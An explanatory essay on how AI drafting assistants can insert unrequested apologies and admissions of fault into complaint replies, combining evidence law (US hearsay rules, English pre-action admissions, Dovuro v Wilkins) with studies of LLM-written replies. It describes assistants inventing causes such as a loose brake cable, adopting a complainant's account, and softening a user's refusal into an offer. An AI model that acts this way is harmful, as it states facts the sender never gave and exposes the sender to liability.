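# Apologies and admissions of fault added by AI drafting assistants

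## Apologies, admissions and the words an assistant adds

A drafting assistant is an AI system that writes or rewrites a message that a person or firm then sends as its own. People use these systems for complaint replies, incident notices and emails during disputes, and they often ask for a warmer tone. A warm reply to someone with a grievance usually includes an apology, and an apology can include an admission of fault. An admission is unrequested if the assistant added it and the user neither stated it nor asked for it. Some unrequested admissions do the sender no harm, but a difference of a few words can give an opponent a fact that she might never have been able to prove.

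Take an invented case. A customer of an English bicycle repair shop writes that her brakes failed two days after a service, that she broke her wrist, and that she wants £1,400. The owner, who has not yet inspected the bicycle, tells an assistant: "Reply, make it warm, say we're looking into it." The draft might contain any of these sentences:

- "We are sorry you were hurt."
- "We are sorry we left the brake cable loose."
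- "We take full responsibility and will cover your costs."

"We are sorry you were hurt" is a sympathy-only apology, which expresses regret without accepting blame (research papers call it a partial apology). The owner could send the same words to a customer who fell because a dog ran into the road. By sending them, the owner does accept that this customer was hurt, with only her word for it so far, but few shops will want to dispute a broken wrist.

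"We are sorry we left the brake cable loose" is a fault-accepting apology, called a full apology in the research papers, because the shop also says it did wrong. The shop is admitting a fact, that someone in the workshop left a particular cable loose. The owner does not know whether this happened and the customer never mentioned a cable, so the assistant has made up a plausible mechanical cause. The shop could still dispute whether the loose cable made the brakes fail, whether the failure broke the customer's wrist, and whether £1,400 is the right sum. But it would have admitted what happened in the workshop, which is probably the hardest part of her case to prove because she was not there.

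"We take full responsibility and will cover your costs" contains no facts about the bicycle. The first half is an admission of liability, a statement that the sender is legally responsible. The second half makes a looser promise than the customer asked for. She named a figure, but the draft offers "your costs", which she could read as including lost wages or a solicitor's bill.

### What counts as an admission

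Apologies and admissions overlap but are not the same, as the Australian law firm Holley Nethercote (2025) reminds its clients in *To Apologise, Or Not To Apologise*. An admission is a party's statement that the other side may use as evidence against it. A party is a person or firm on one side of a lawsuit. An admission need not contain the word "admit" or "sorry", and it need not be true.

The Federal Rules of Evidence, which govern trials in US federal courts, set this out more explicitly than most sources. Hearsay, in those rules, is a statement that someone made outside the current trial and that a party now offers to prove the truth of what it asserts. Courts generally exclude it. Rule 801(d)(2), in the text that the U.S. House of Representatives publishes, takes an opposing party's statement out of the definition of hearsay, so the exclusion never applies. The rule covers what the party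 itself said, what it showed that it "adopted or believed to be true", what a person it authorised said on the subject, and what its agent or employee said about a matter within the job. (A further category, for conspirators, has no bearing on repair shops.)

The federal rule does not require the statement to be damaging. Its drafters dropped the word "admissions" from the heading in 2011, and they explain in their note in the U.S. Code (2013) that a statement can fall within the rule even if it "admitted" nothing and did not hurt the party when made. So in a US federal court, even "we're looking into it" would qualify if the customer used it, for example, to show when the shop learned of the accident. New York's judges use a narrower definition. Under New York State Courts' *8.03 Admission by Party*, a guide to the state's evidence law, the statement must be inconsistent with the party's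 position in the case.

American authorities mostly hold that people can admit things they do not know first-hand, though the owner might object. The facts of *Mahlandt v. Wild Canid Survival & Research Center, Inc* (1978), a federal appeal in the Eighth Circuit, are similar to those of the bicycle shop. Kenneth Poos, director of education at a wildlife centre, kept a wolf called Sophie at his home. A neighbour saw her standing over a three-year-old boy in the yard, but nobody saw how he was injured. Poos was out at the time. He came home, talked to the people there, and left a note on the door of the centre's president: "Sophie bit a child that came in our back yard."

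The trial judge kept the note from the jury because Poos had no personal knowledge of a bite, and the jury found for the defence. The appeal court ordered a new trial. The note was Poos's own statement about an animal he looked after as part of his job, so the family could use it against both him and his employer. The decision is uncomfortable because the note may well have been wrong. An expert on wolves testified that the cuts were not bites, and the scars on the boy's thigh appeared to match the barbs on the fence. In the appeal court's view, the jury should have seen the note and weighed this evidence against it.

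The wildlife centre also argued that the rule applied only to statements made to outsiders. The court rejected this argument, so keeping an incident report inside the firm does not by itself protect it.

A second animal case shows how an apology can admit a fact. In *Berkowitz v. Simone*, a Rhode Island decision described in the *Ross v. Hanson* judgment on Justia, a dog owner told a girl's mother that "she was sorry her dog had bitten Carmen" and that she should have got rid of the dog when it bit another girl. She had seen neither bite, but the court held her words admissible because an admission can rest on what other people said if the speaker has adopted it as her own. Her apology has the same form as the shop's "We are sorry you were hurt", which assumes only that there was an injury, but hers assumed that her dog had bitten the girl. "We are sorry your brakes failed after our service"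 sounds like sympathy but would concede more than the shop's owner knows.

An easy way to avoid this is to attribute the claim. The New York Appellate Digest (2019) reports a case in which the defendant had said only that she had heard an earlier incident happened as others described it. The court treated this as an admission that she had heard the story, not that the story was true. The Eighth Circuit made the same distinction in the wolf case when it contrasted Poos's flat assertion with a statement beginning "I was told that". A shop that writes "You tell us that your brakes failed two days after the service" therefore admits only that it read the customer's email, and the sentence sounds no colder than the alternatives.

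These American decisions do not bind English judges, but English law is the same on the basic point. In the Court of Appeal case *Stoke On Trent City Council v Walley* (2006), Lord Justice Brooke remarked that an admission of liability made before proceedings would always have had evidential value for the person who received it.

### "Admission against interest"

Anyone who looks this subject up will soon meet the phrase "admission against interest", which runs two different rules together.

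Apart from the rule about a party's own statement, Rule 804(b)(3) makes an exception to the hearsay rule for a "statement against interest" by anyone, not only a party. The speaker must be unavailable at trial, for instance because of death, serious illness or a refusal to testify. The statement must also have been so damaging to the speaker's money, property or legal position when made that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it was true. According to an evidence textbook on vLex, a legal database, these statements are reliable because the speaker believed they were damaging, and they are needed because the speaker is absent.

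According to the original drafters' note in the U.S. Code, a party's own statement is admissible because of the adversary system and needs no guarantee of trustworthiness. A Missouri court, quoted in vLex's *Section 16.5 Admissions of a Party-Opponent*, reasoned that a party has no need to cross-examine himself because he already knows why he made the statement.

The mix-up is common. *Admission Against Interest Definition*, on Nolo's popular legal reference site, describes a hearsay exception for damaging statements by "another person". The Missouri practice book says that courts have sometimes used the same phrase for a party's own admission. The wolf judgment opens by calling the disputed evidence "statements against interest", but decides the appeal under the other rule. The drafters cited this confusion as one reason for the new heading in 2011.

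The distinction matters a good deal when software drafted the message. If the test were the one in Rule 804(b)(3), the shop owner could reasonably argue that some people send "we left the brake cable loose" without believing it, because an assistant wrote it and they were in a hurry. Under Rule 801(d)(2), that argument does not keep the sentence out of evidence, but the owner can still use it to argue that the sentence deserves little weight.

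### Formal and informal admissions

Once let into evidence, an ordinary admission, which American courts call an evidentiary admission, is one piece of evidence among others and does not decide the case by itself. The owner could testify that the email went out before anyone had looked at the bicycle, and produce a mechanic's report that the cable was tight. A judge might accept that explanation, or might think that a shop would not volunteer such a statement without a reason.

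A party makes a formal admission inside the lawsuit, and it removes the point from dispute. In *Martinez v. Bally's*, the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, described it as a formal concession in the pleadings (the written statements of each side's case) or in an agreed statement of facts, binding on the party that makes it. An evidentiary admission is a statement that someone made for some independent purpose, and a complaint reply is a fair example. In *Stewart v. Alunday* (2016), the Indiana Court of Appeals corrected a trial judge who had confused the two. The judge had found that a doctor made a judicial admission, the American name for the formal kind, by testifying that he had breached the standard of care, but had then weighed it with the rest of the evidence. The appeals court explained that a judge or jury may accept or reject an evidentiary admission, but that a judicial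 admission is conclusive.

If the shop were American, the owner's email would be an evidentiary admission. English procedure also has an intermediate category of admission, which has grown stronger over the past twenty years.

In *Walley*, a refuse collector hurt his knee climbing down from a council lorry. In June 2003 an employee of the council's loss adjusters, the firm handling the claim, wrote that liability "would not be in issue". The firm later concluded that the employee was incompetent and dismissed him, and in May 2004 the council's solicitors withdrew the admission. Two judges held the council to the admission, but the Court of Appeal reversed them. It held that an admission made before proceedings was only evidence, so the council needed no permission to withdraw it. To have the defence struck out, the claimant would usually have to show bad faith, or prejudice to a fair trial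 such as the loss of a witness or a piece of physical evidence, and he could show only that he was disappointed.

His barrister had also argued that the admission was a binding agreement, like a settlement splitting the blame. The council's barrister replied that each side gives something up in a settlement, whereas a person who receives a bare admission has given nothing for it. The court decided the appeal on other grounds. The same argument could arise over the promise in "will cover your costs", though the council's objection would be weaker if the customer had agreed to drop her claim in return.

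Lord Justice Brooke said in the same judgment that pre-action admissions deserved more force, at least those made in reply to a formal letter of claim. The rule-makers then gave them more. Buckingham, in *Fessing Up*, a barrister's note on the changes, explains that a new rule first covered certain kinds of injury and clinical claim, and that since 1 October 2023 a replacement has covered civil claims of any description. Under Part 14 of the Civil Procedure Rules, which the Ministry of Justice publishes, a person may "by notice in writing" admit the whole or any part of another party's case before proceedings start. From then on:

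- before proceedings, the person who made the admission can withdraw it only if the recipient agrees;
- once proceedings have begun, withdrawal generally needs the court's permission;
- the recipient can ask the court for judgment on the admission.

Separate provisions apply to some low-value injury claims.

The text of the rule does not make clear whether a friendly email from a bicycle shop would count as such a notice. The rule requires writing, but not a lawyer, a form or the word "admission". The customer's solicitor could at least argue that "We take full responsibility" admits her whole case and that the mention of the loose cable admits part of it. The solicitor would have very little basis for arguing that "We are sorry you were hurt" is an admission.

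If the argument succeeded, the owner would need a judge's permission to withdraw the admission. The judge must consider all the circumstances, including the reasons for withdrawing, the conduct of the parties, any prejudice to either side, the stage the case has reached, the strength of the claim, and whether there is new evidence that was not available when the admission was made. That last factor would suit the owner badly, since a report on the bicycle would be new only because nobody had looked at the bicycle before sending the email. In *Too Little, Too Late*, Warner (2025), another barrister, describes withdrawing a pre-action admission as difficult.

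Four questions determine how a sentence like these could affect the sender. The first is whether the other side can use it in evidence. Usually they can, although apology statutes keep some apologies out, and the "without prejudice" rule protects genuine attempts to settle. The second is what it proves, since "we left the cable loose" states a fact and "full responsibility" states a legal conclusion. The third is whether it affects the sender's insurance or the time limit for suing. A policy may forbid admissions without the insurer's consent, and a signed acknowledgment of a debt can restart the time limit. The fourth is whose statement it is when the owner asked for warmth and the software added the detail about the brake cable.

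## What language models add to complaint replies and workplace emails

The loose brake cable comes from an invented case, so it doesn't show whether real assistants write sentences like that. Several teams of researchers have measured how much people like AI-written complaint replies, how AI rewriting changes the tone and meaning of a text, and when chatbots apologise on their own behalf. None of them counted how often an assistant accepts blame that the user had not accepted, so their work gives no rate for unrequested admissions.

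### Nineteen complaints to a Singapore hospital

The study closest to the shop's situation is an early one. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Patient Complaint Resolution* (2024), Yong, Tung and colleagues used 19 complaint emails that National University Hospital in Singapore received between August 2022 and February 2023, along with the replies its patient relations staff had written. In August 2023 they had OpenAI's GPT-4 write its own replies to the same complaints. OpenAI has replaced that model several times since, so the results may not hold for current products.

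The researchers told the model to act as a patient relations manager in a busy public hospital and answer the email in at most 250 words, or 350 if the case was complex. They did not ask for warmth or an apology. According to their methods section, they also did not tell the model what the hospital had found out about any of the complaints.

They then showed both replies to 188 people, 115 of whom worked in health care, in random order and without saying who or what had written them. GPT-4's replies had a median score of 8 out of 10 for empathy, appropriateness, quality and satisfaction. The staff's replies scored 4 for empathy and 5 for the other three. The raters also chose which reply they would rather receive if they were the patient. According to the abstract, between 87.2% and 97.3% chose GPT-4's, depending on the complaint, but the detailed results include lower shares of 78.7% and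 81.4% for two complaints about disrespectful staff. Raters from outside health care chose the staff's replies somewhat more often than those who worked in it, by 8 to 17 percentage points in seven of the 19 cases.

GPT-4 also wrote three times as much as the staff, averaging 238 words per reply against their 76. Length accounts for only part of the gap in scores. The staff's longer replies scored better than their short ones, but one staff reply of 195 words still scored lower than six GPT-4 replies of about that length. Yong and colleagues think that the model's "more polite and accommodating" language helped. A reply can accommodate a patient through its tone or by conceding something, and the four scales do not distinguish between the two.

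The study did not measure legal exposure, and its scales did not cover whether a reply was true, whether it accepted fault, or whether the hospital would be wise to send it. The raters imagined themselves as the patient, who loses nothing when a hospital admits too much. The hospital's lawyers might have ranked the replies very differently, especially in the one case that directly alleged medical negligence. There, 85.6% of raters preferred GPT-4's reply, even though the staff's reply was the 195-word one. Unfortunately, the paper prints neither reply, which matters because an admission would probably have cost the hospital more in that case than in any other.

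A month later, three doctors in Nanchang wrote to the journal, worried that nobody can inspect the reasoning behind a model's reply, which could complicate a hospital's legal responsibilities (Wei, Hu and Wu, 2024, *Considerations and Challenges in the Application of Large Language Models*). They did not discuss admissions of fault, and the study's corresponding author declined to respond.

### "Has since been counselled"

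Yong and colleagues print one pair of replies in full. A patient had complained that an employee at a clinic counter gave a "death stare" and spoke rudely. GPT-4's reply states that the hospital immediately told the clinic manager, and that "Staff BBB has since been counselled regarding her behavior". It adds that the hospital will monitor her closely and make her conduct a significant part of her annual review.

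This looks at first like a clear case of fabrication. Neither the complaint nor the prompt mentions a manager, counselling or a review. If the model had no other information, it made up an investigation and its outcome and reported both to the patient as fact.

But the staff's reply contains the same facts. It also says that the clinic manager had counselled the employee, that the hospital would monitor her performance closely, and that her yearly review would reflect it. A model might well include counselling, which is a stock phrase in such letters, but it is less likely to have produced the clinic manager, the close monitoring and the yearly review by chance. Someone may have given the model the outcome of the case, or edited its reply afterwards to make the pair comparable, without recording this in the methods section. The supplement seems unlikely to show whether this happened. The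 journal lists two files with Yong et al (2024), a table of preferences by subgroup and a table of scores by occupation, and neither title suggests prompts or case notes. The published record therefore does not show where the sentence came from, and there is no basis for citing it as a proven fabrication.

The pair still shows how much a reply can concede without a fault-accepting apology. The staff wrote "We are sorry for your experience" and GPT-4 wrote "We sincerely regret the experience you had", and both express only sympathy. Neither reply says outright that the employee was rude, but both imply that the hospital looked into the complaint and found some merit in it, because managers do not usually counsel people who have done nothing wrong.

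GPT-4's version goes slightly further, specifying that the manager had counselled the staff member about her behaviour, where the staff wrote only that the manager had counselled "the said staff". GPT-4 also added that the hospital acted "immediately" and assured the patient that "your voice has initiated change", neither of which is in the staff's reply. These look like embellishments even if someone supplied the model with the facts. They do little harm in a dispute about manners, but in a complaint about a missed diagnosis, a letter volunteering that the hospital had since counselled the doctor about her conduct would be very useful to the patient's solicitor. The bicycle shop's equivalent would be "We have spoken to the mechanic about his work on your brakes", which contains no apology but still reveals that the shop found something wrong.

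Yong and colleagues report that the model did not propose any impractical remedies. They also say that the complaints were straightforward and needed little fact-finding, and that a person should still check what the model writes because it has no information about a particular hospital's policies. The bicycle shop's case does need fact-finding, since the right reply depends on an inspection that has not happened yet.

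### Rewriting a blunt email

People often write the first draft themselves and ask an assistant to improve it. Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, studied this with a game called HR Simulator, in which the player, a human-resources officer at a fictional company, writes emails in five awkward situations. In one, a new engineer wants a private office that company policy does not allow him. In another, the officer must persuade a father who has a new baby and was hired to work remotely to start coming into the office. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, plays the recipient and judges whether the email achieved its goal. The researchers analysed more than 600 emails, some written by people, some by models, and some drafted by people and rewritten by models.

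Another model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored each paragraph of the emails from 1 to 7 for three qualities, including formality and empathy, and the scores were then averaged. Formality runs from blunt or casual to polished and corporate. Empathy runs from "cold, no compromise or concern" to "warm, accommodating, clearly empathetic". An email can therefore score higher on empathy by sounding kind or by making a concession, and the score alone does not show which.

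Nguyen and colleagues define tact as getting the message across without over-communicating in ways that cause trouble later. They wrote a separate scoring guide for each situation. An email about the private office loses points for offering noise-cancelling headphones as a consolation, and any mention of the engineer's salary earns it a 1. An email to the father loses points for offering too many perks. In a third situation, the company is considering rehiring a junior engineer it had let go for poor work, and an "overly soft, apologetic" tone counts as tactless because it plays down his mistakes. The guides measure unwise generosity fairly well, but none of the five covers whether the email accepts fault on the company's behalf.

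The models' own emails were nearly all formal and empathetic, while people's emails varied much more. When a model rewrote a person's email, it made it more formal and empathetic. The less formal and empathetic the original was, the more the model changed it.

In two of the paper's examples, the model changed the substance of the message as well as its tone. One player told the father that the company was "very rigid" and would not take special circumstances into account. The version by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, congratulated him on his newborn son and said that the officer wanted to "discuss our upcoming workplace changes". He could reasonably read this as an invitation to negotiate, although the player had flatly refused. In the rehiring case, a player listed "poor work ethic" among the core issues, but GPT-4o's version opened by acknowledging "the effort and time" that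 the engineer had put in. The criticism may appear later in the email. Even so, written praise from the company for his effort could help the engineer if he sued over his dismissal.

The researchers also tried to make emails less empathetic and less formal, but they tested only Qwen 3 30B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. When they asked it to rewrite emails to score 1 out of 7 on both measures, it failed until they showed it examples of curt emails written by people. A user who asks for a cool, brief email may still have to remove the warmth by hand.

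People have good reason to accept the rewriting, because it seems to work. When GPT-4o judged the attempts, people passed 23.5% of theirs, while the two best models, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, passed 48% and 54%. Messages that a person drafted and a model rewrote often did better than messages written by either alone. But passing means only that the message persuaded a simulated employee. The game does not cover what happens if the dispute reaches an employment tribunal.

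Nguyen and colleagues compared ten judge models and found that the weaker ones tended to prefer less tactful emails. GPT-4o praised the specific, appealing examples in one email about the private office. The newer GPT 5.2 objected to "unverifiable anecdotes" in the same email and to a hint that the engineer might qualify for an office later, which could "set expectations beyond the stated policy". Another email offered the father a private room with a crib. GPT-4o praised the offer as a response to his concerns, while GPT 5.2 questioned whether the company could provide such a room. Nguyen and colleagues do not say whether people or models wrote these two emails, so the emails are not evidence that models invent promises. The judgments do suggest that asking a weak model to check a draft may do more harm than good, since it may approve a sentence that should be removed.

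Tact scores reported by Nguyen and colleagues are also evidence against the idea that models generally give away more than people do. They compared four models with people in each of five situations, for 20 comparisons in total. The models' own emails had the higher average score in 19 of them, and so did the emails that models had rewritten. However, the human baseline was low. One player threatened to kill the junior engineer, and none of the players had anything at stake.

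The tone scores also warrant some caution, because two people checked them against their own ratings on only four emails, and the agreement figures in the paper's text do not match those in its table. None of the five situations involves a customer complaint.

### Changes of meaning

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) tested whether rewriting changes what a text says. Models revised essays that people had written in 2021, before these tools were widely released, in line with feedback from experts. The meaning changed significantly even when the models were told to correct only the grammar. In a separate experiment with live users, heavy use of a model led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question they were supposed to answer.

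If complaint replies drift in the same way, an assistant may remove a denial. Suppose the shop's owner tested the brakes before returning the bicycle and wrote, "The brakes were working when you collected it." A more neutral version might be, "We are looking into what may have happened with your brakes." That is not an admission, but the owner has lost the only firm statement in his favour, and the customer's solicitor may later ask why he did not make it at the time.

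*Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that when models rewrote personal narratives, they removed causal connectives, such as "because", and made the prose more abstract, whether the prompt said "improve" or only "rewrite". In the shop's reply, the same changes could remove an admission of fault or imply one. A model that makes them should be less likely to write "we left the brake cable loose" and more likely to write something like "we fell short of our usual standards", which gives the customer no facts about the workshop. But it might also delete a reason that protects the sender. "We are refunding your service fee because you are a regular customer" presents the refund as goodwill. Without the reason, the customer will probably assume one of her own, such as that the shop was at fault.

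*How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), a third study, is more reassuring. Models rewrote scientific claims in everyday ways, such as correcting the grammar or making the tone more cautious, under an instruction to preserve the meaning. Four specialists in language processing checked 282 of the rewritten claims and agreed that changes of meaning were uncommon, perhaps because of the instruction, or perhaps because a single scientific claim is easier to keep intact than an essay. But even these specialists, who were looking for changes, disagreed about which claims had changed, so a shop owner skimming a draft between customers will probably miss some.

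### Apologising without being at fault

The philosophers Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz write in *Chatbot apologies* (2025) that chatbots "apologize *a lot*". They give examples from 2023 and 2024 but no count. In one, a user opened a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by complaining that a wrong answer "the other day" had cost him $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry to hear that and promised to provide the correct information "this time". The user's complaint was its only evidence that there had been an earlier answer and that it was wrong.

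A user asked Google's Gemini why the surgeon in its story was a man. Gemini blamed "a subconscious bias on my part" and apologised. The explanation may be roughly right about the text the model learned from, but Gemini had no evident way to check what had happened in this story. It gave a plausible cause in response to a complaint, much as the shop's assistant did with the brake cable.

*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. The researchers told each model how the last round had gone and asked whether it wanted to apologise. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always apologised after betraying the other player and rarely did so after cooperating. Mistral Large 3, however, apologised in all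 30 trials in which it had cooperated, the other player had betrayed it, and it had no information about earlier rounds. Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes apologised after both players had cooperated, but only in a version of the game where cooperation carried a heavier penalty.

These rates will not carry over to emails, because the models were apologising for themselves, the apologies had no consequences for them, and the question introduced the idea of apologising. Differences between models do seem likely to carry over, so a firm that has tested one assistant has learned little about another.

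Magnus and colleagues think that chatbots apologise so readily because they echo what people say. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, likewise connect the fluency of these apologies with training on huge amounts of human writing. They showed 162 people pairs of apologies from a chatbot that had made a mistake, and people generally preferred the apology that explained how the mistake had come about. However, people preferred the more sympathetic version when the chatbot had suggested nursing or teaching to a girl, and they had no clear preference when it had made up a reference to an article. The researchers designed the mistakes and wrote the apologies themselves, so they could always supply an explanation. An assistant writing for the bicycle shop has no explanation to give, because nobody has yet found out why the brakes failed.

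### From "make it warm" to an admission

Together, these findings suggest how the owner's harmless instruction could produce the sentence about the cable. Evidence supports some of the steps, and the rest are inference.

An assistant's training is probably one reason it adds apologies and admissions of fault. Developers commonly have people compare two answers to the same request, then train the assistant to make answers like the preferred one more likely. If the people comparing complaint replies favour longer, warmer and more accommodating ones, the model will learn to write that kind. Yong and colleagues showed that raters do favour such replies, at least over a hospital's rather curt ones. But their raters were answering a survey, not training a model, and none of these studies tested how preference training affects apologies. The link is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one,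 because someone comparing two complaint replies is likely to read them as the customer would, and the customer doesn't bear the consequences of an admission.

The request for warmth then leads the assistant to imitate customer-service letters, in which firms often accept responsibility for the problem and describe what they have done about it. People normally write such letters after somebody has looked into the complaint, as the clinic manager in Singapore presumably had, but a model can produce one when nobody has. Magnus and colleagues argue that imitation explains chatbot apologies in general, and Wei and colleagues make a similar point about the empathy in GPT-4's replies to patients. Both teams base their arguments on how these systems work, and neither ran an experiment to test them.

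The assistant then needs material for the letter. The owner said only that the shop is looking into it, while the customer's email mentions the service, the brakes, the two days, the broken wrist and the £1,400. If the assistant draws on her email, it may repeat her account as though the shop agreed with it, and write "We are sorry your brakes failed after our service." If it draws on general knowledge of bicycles, it may supply a common cause of brake failure, such as a loose cable. Copilot adopted a complaint in its reply about the $130, and Gemini's "subconscious bias" is at least close to supplying a cause, but both were apologising for themselves. The Singapore reply would be the best example of a model doing this for somebody else, if it were clear what information the model had.

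The risk is different if the owner writes his own reply and asks the assistant to soften it. "We do not accept that our work caused your accident" would score very low for empathy, and Nguyen and colleagues found that models change such low-scoring emails the most. The studies of essays and narratives show that the meaning can change along with the style. It is a plausible guess that softening sometimes turns a denial into an admission, but none of these researchers tested it.

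Finally, the sentence reaches the customer only if the owner misses it and sends the reply. He has one advantage over the specialists who checked the scientific claims, because he knows he has not inspected the bicycle. He should notice a made-up detail about a cable if he reads the draft properly. "We are sorry your brakes failed after our service" is much easier to miss because it sounds like ordinary politeness.

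An assistant could avoid adding unsupported facts or admissions of fault by asking the person replying what they know, and developers' rules for their assistants may encourage this. Data on how often assistants make these additions are missing but would not be hard to collect. Researchers could give several current models the same complaints, with a note of exactly what the person replying knows, and ask for a warm reply in half of the cases and a plain one in the rest. Lawyers who did not know which kind of reply had been requested could then mark every sentence that accepts fault or states a fact not in the note.

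## The seed company's apology: Dovuro v Wilkins

An unrequested admission matters most if the dispute reaches court, where a judge must decide what the words prove. Australian judges considered this question in unusual detail after a seed company apologised for selling canola mixed with a few weed seeds. Its managers wrote the apologies in 1996, saying "This situation should not have occurred" and "We got it wrong", and referring to the company's duty of care. A drafting assistant could easily produce the same phrases. The company lost its first appeal because of them and won only in the country's highest court.

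### Weeds that nobody saw growing

Dovuro, a seed distributor in Victoria, believed that many Australian farmers wanted a new strain of canola that could survive triazine, a herbicide used against wild radish. According to the Federal Court of Australia's trial judgment, *Wilkins v Dovuro Pty Ltd* (1999), the company had farmers in New Zealand multiply the strain over the summer so it would have enough seed for the 1996 planting season. It imported 6,720 bags and made 2,700 of them available in Western Australia. The labels read "Minimum 99% Purity", and the seed met that standard. But tests in New Zealand had found traces of three weeds (cleavers, redshank and field madder), and Dovuro had the results before it sold the seed. No Australian law prohibited any of the three, and quarantine officers released the seed.

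The Wilkins family, who farmed in the Western Australian wheatbelt, sowed a tonne of the seed. Then a rural newspaper reported that another farmer had found foreign seeds in his canola, and on 5 July 1996 the state authorities declared all three weeds prohibited plants. They advised growers to clean their machinery, keep livestock out of the affected paddocks and destroy seed harvested there for at least five years. These precautions cost the growers money, although no farmer reported finding any of the weeds. By May 1998 the authorities had cancelled the declarations for two of the three.

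That July William Tapp, Dovuro's general manager, apologised to growers in a media release and wrote that the situation "should not have occurred". He explained that strong demand had led the company to take the unusual step of growing seed in New Zealand, and that the rush to distribute it before planting had added to the pressure. Eamonn Rath, the manager for the western region, sent letters of apology. In one that the trial judge considered typical, he gave some background but stressed that it "does not excuse Dovuro in failing in its duty of care to inform growers", and added, "We got it wrong in this case".

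The family sued in April 1998, for themselves and for other growers who had bought the seed. To prove negligence, they had to show that Dovuro owed them a duty to take reasonable care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused them loss. Dovuro's barrister conceded the duty at the end of the trial, so the argument was mainly about breach. In December 1999 Justice Wilcox found that the company had been negligent. He held that it could have telephoned the state's weed specialists and should have told growers what was in the bags. He treated the company's letters and media release as significant admissions.

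### How the apologies decided the first appeal

Three judges heard Dovuro's appeal, the Federal Court of Australia's *Dovuro Pty Ltd v Wilkins* (2000).

Justice Finkelstein thought Dovuro had done nothing wrong. It would have had to ask five government departments about the weeds, and he could not see what the company should have done if one had replied that it would look into the matter. The label followed the accepted practice of the seed trade and made clear that the bag was not pure canola. He also thought a seed merchant could not have foreseen how the state would react.

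Justice Gyles agreed with almost all of this, but he could not dismiss the apologies. He accepted that they did not identify precisely what was wrong with the seed or what Dovuro should have done about it, that a company might apologise for commercial reasons, and that Wilcox could have disregarded them. But Wilcox had watched the people who wrote them give evidence, and listing the weeds on the label would have been simple and cheap. Gyles therefore let the finding stand, though he said that Finkelstein's analysis would have persuaded him to reject the growers' case if he had been deciding the facts himself.

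Justice Branson also upheld the finding. She gave little weight to the apology in the media release, because an apology may express only regret. She gave more weight to the explanation Tapp had included with it. She reasoned that if Dovuro had been short of time, then with more time it would have either cleaned the seed more thoroughly or made inquiries and, if necessary, warned growers. Rath's letters suggested to her that it would have done the latter.

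So two of the three judges would have rejected the negligence claim on the rest of the evidence, but Dovuro still lost. The company unsuccessfully asked the court to reconsider for this reason.

Branson's reasoning should worry anyone who lets an assistant explain a mistake. Suppose the bicycle shop's draft reads, "This should not have happened, but spring is our busiest time of year." Even if the owner sees this as a mild excuse, on Branson's approach it implies that the mechanic would have done something differently in a quieter week, and the customer's solicitor would ask what. There is some reason for assistants to add such explanations, since Ashktorab and colleagues found that people generally preferred chatbot apologies that explained the mistake.

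### What the High Court made of them

The company won *Dovuro Pty Limited v Wilkins* (2003) in the High Court of Australia in September 2003, by five judges to two. The majority's main reason was that Dovuro could not reasonably have foreseen that the state would prohibit three weeds that no Australian government had prohibited before. The court's one-page public summary, *Dovuro Pty Limited v Robert John Wilkins* (2003), does not mention the apologies. But the growers were relying on them, so the judges had to consider how much weight to give them.

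Justice Gummow focused on Rath's phrase "duty of care". Saying that a company failed in its duty of care means applying a legal standard to the facts, and Rath was a regional manager. Gummow drew on an earlier judgment by Justice Glass, which discussed a witness who admits that he was negligent, or that his grandfather was mentally fit to make a will. Glass called such an answer "by definition valueless", because the witness does not know the standard he is supposed to apply. In Gummow's view, a party can admit facts, and the court can then draw the legal conclusion. Another judge had written that a party can admit a mixture of fact and law, or even a point of law, but Gummow thought this too wide. He held that Dovuro's "so-called 'admissions'" gave no basis for finding it negligent. Justices McHugh and Heydon agreed with him.

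Gummow was more willing to let courts receive admissions of fact, even from someone who relied on what others had told him, much as the American court did with the note about the wolf. This distinction is sensible because second-hand information about a bite may be correct, and it can help a judge who did not see what happened. The judge must decide whether someone's conduct was negligent, though, and a regional manager's opinion on that is not much help.

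Gummow also treated formal admissions in the pleadings separately. The manager's letter about the duty of care proved very little, but Dovuro could not withdraw its barrister's concession in court that it owed the growers that duty. A majority of the first appeal court refused to allow the withdrawal. In the High Court, three judges would also have held the company to the concession, and the others did not need to decide the point.

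Rath's letter gives Gummow's view some support. Rath ended it by stating that Dovuro "did not break any regulation, and all its actions were legal at the time". A lawyer who meant to concede negligence would hardly have added that. Rath probably used "duty of care" as many people do, to mean that the company should have treated its customers better.

In a joint judgment, Justices Hayne and Callinan accepted that an apology can amount to an admission of facts, but they were more concerned about hindsight. At the trial, Wilcox had pressed one of Dovuro's witnesses on what he might have done differently, and the witness replied that "looking back" he probably would not have grown seed in New Zealand at all. The two judges thought that neither this answer nor the apologies showed what Dovuro should have done with the knowledge it had when it distributed the seed. The same objection would apply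 to "This should not have happened" and to many promises to do better next time, both of which are common in warm complaint replies.

### "I let you down" and "I was going too fast"

Chief Justice Gleeson dissented and would have left the finding of negligence in place, but he gave the clearest guidance on how to read an apology. He advised caution about admissions by people who have a private or commercial reason to keep someone's goodwill. A judge must also work out precisely what the speaker is admitting. If a driver says to an injured passenger, "I am sorry, I let you down", the words may mean little or nothing, but "I am sorry, I was going too fast" may be very significant.

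Gleeson agreed that Rath's letter was no use as an admission that Dovuro had fallen short of a legal standard, because there was no evidence that Rath knew what the standard was. So four of the seven judges took this view, including one who thought Dovuro should lose. But Gleeson believed the letter still had some value without the legal phrase. Rath, who managed Dovuro's business in the region, thought the company had no excuse for failing to tell growers about the weeds. This made it easier for Wilcox to conclude that growers would have cared about them. Two growers had also testified to this, and one of them said he would have refused the seed because it was "not worth all the hassle".

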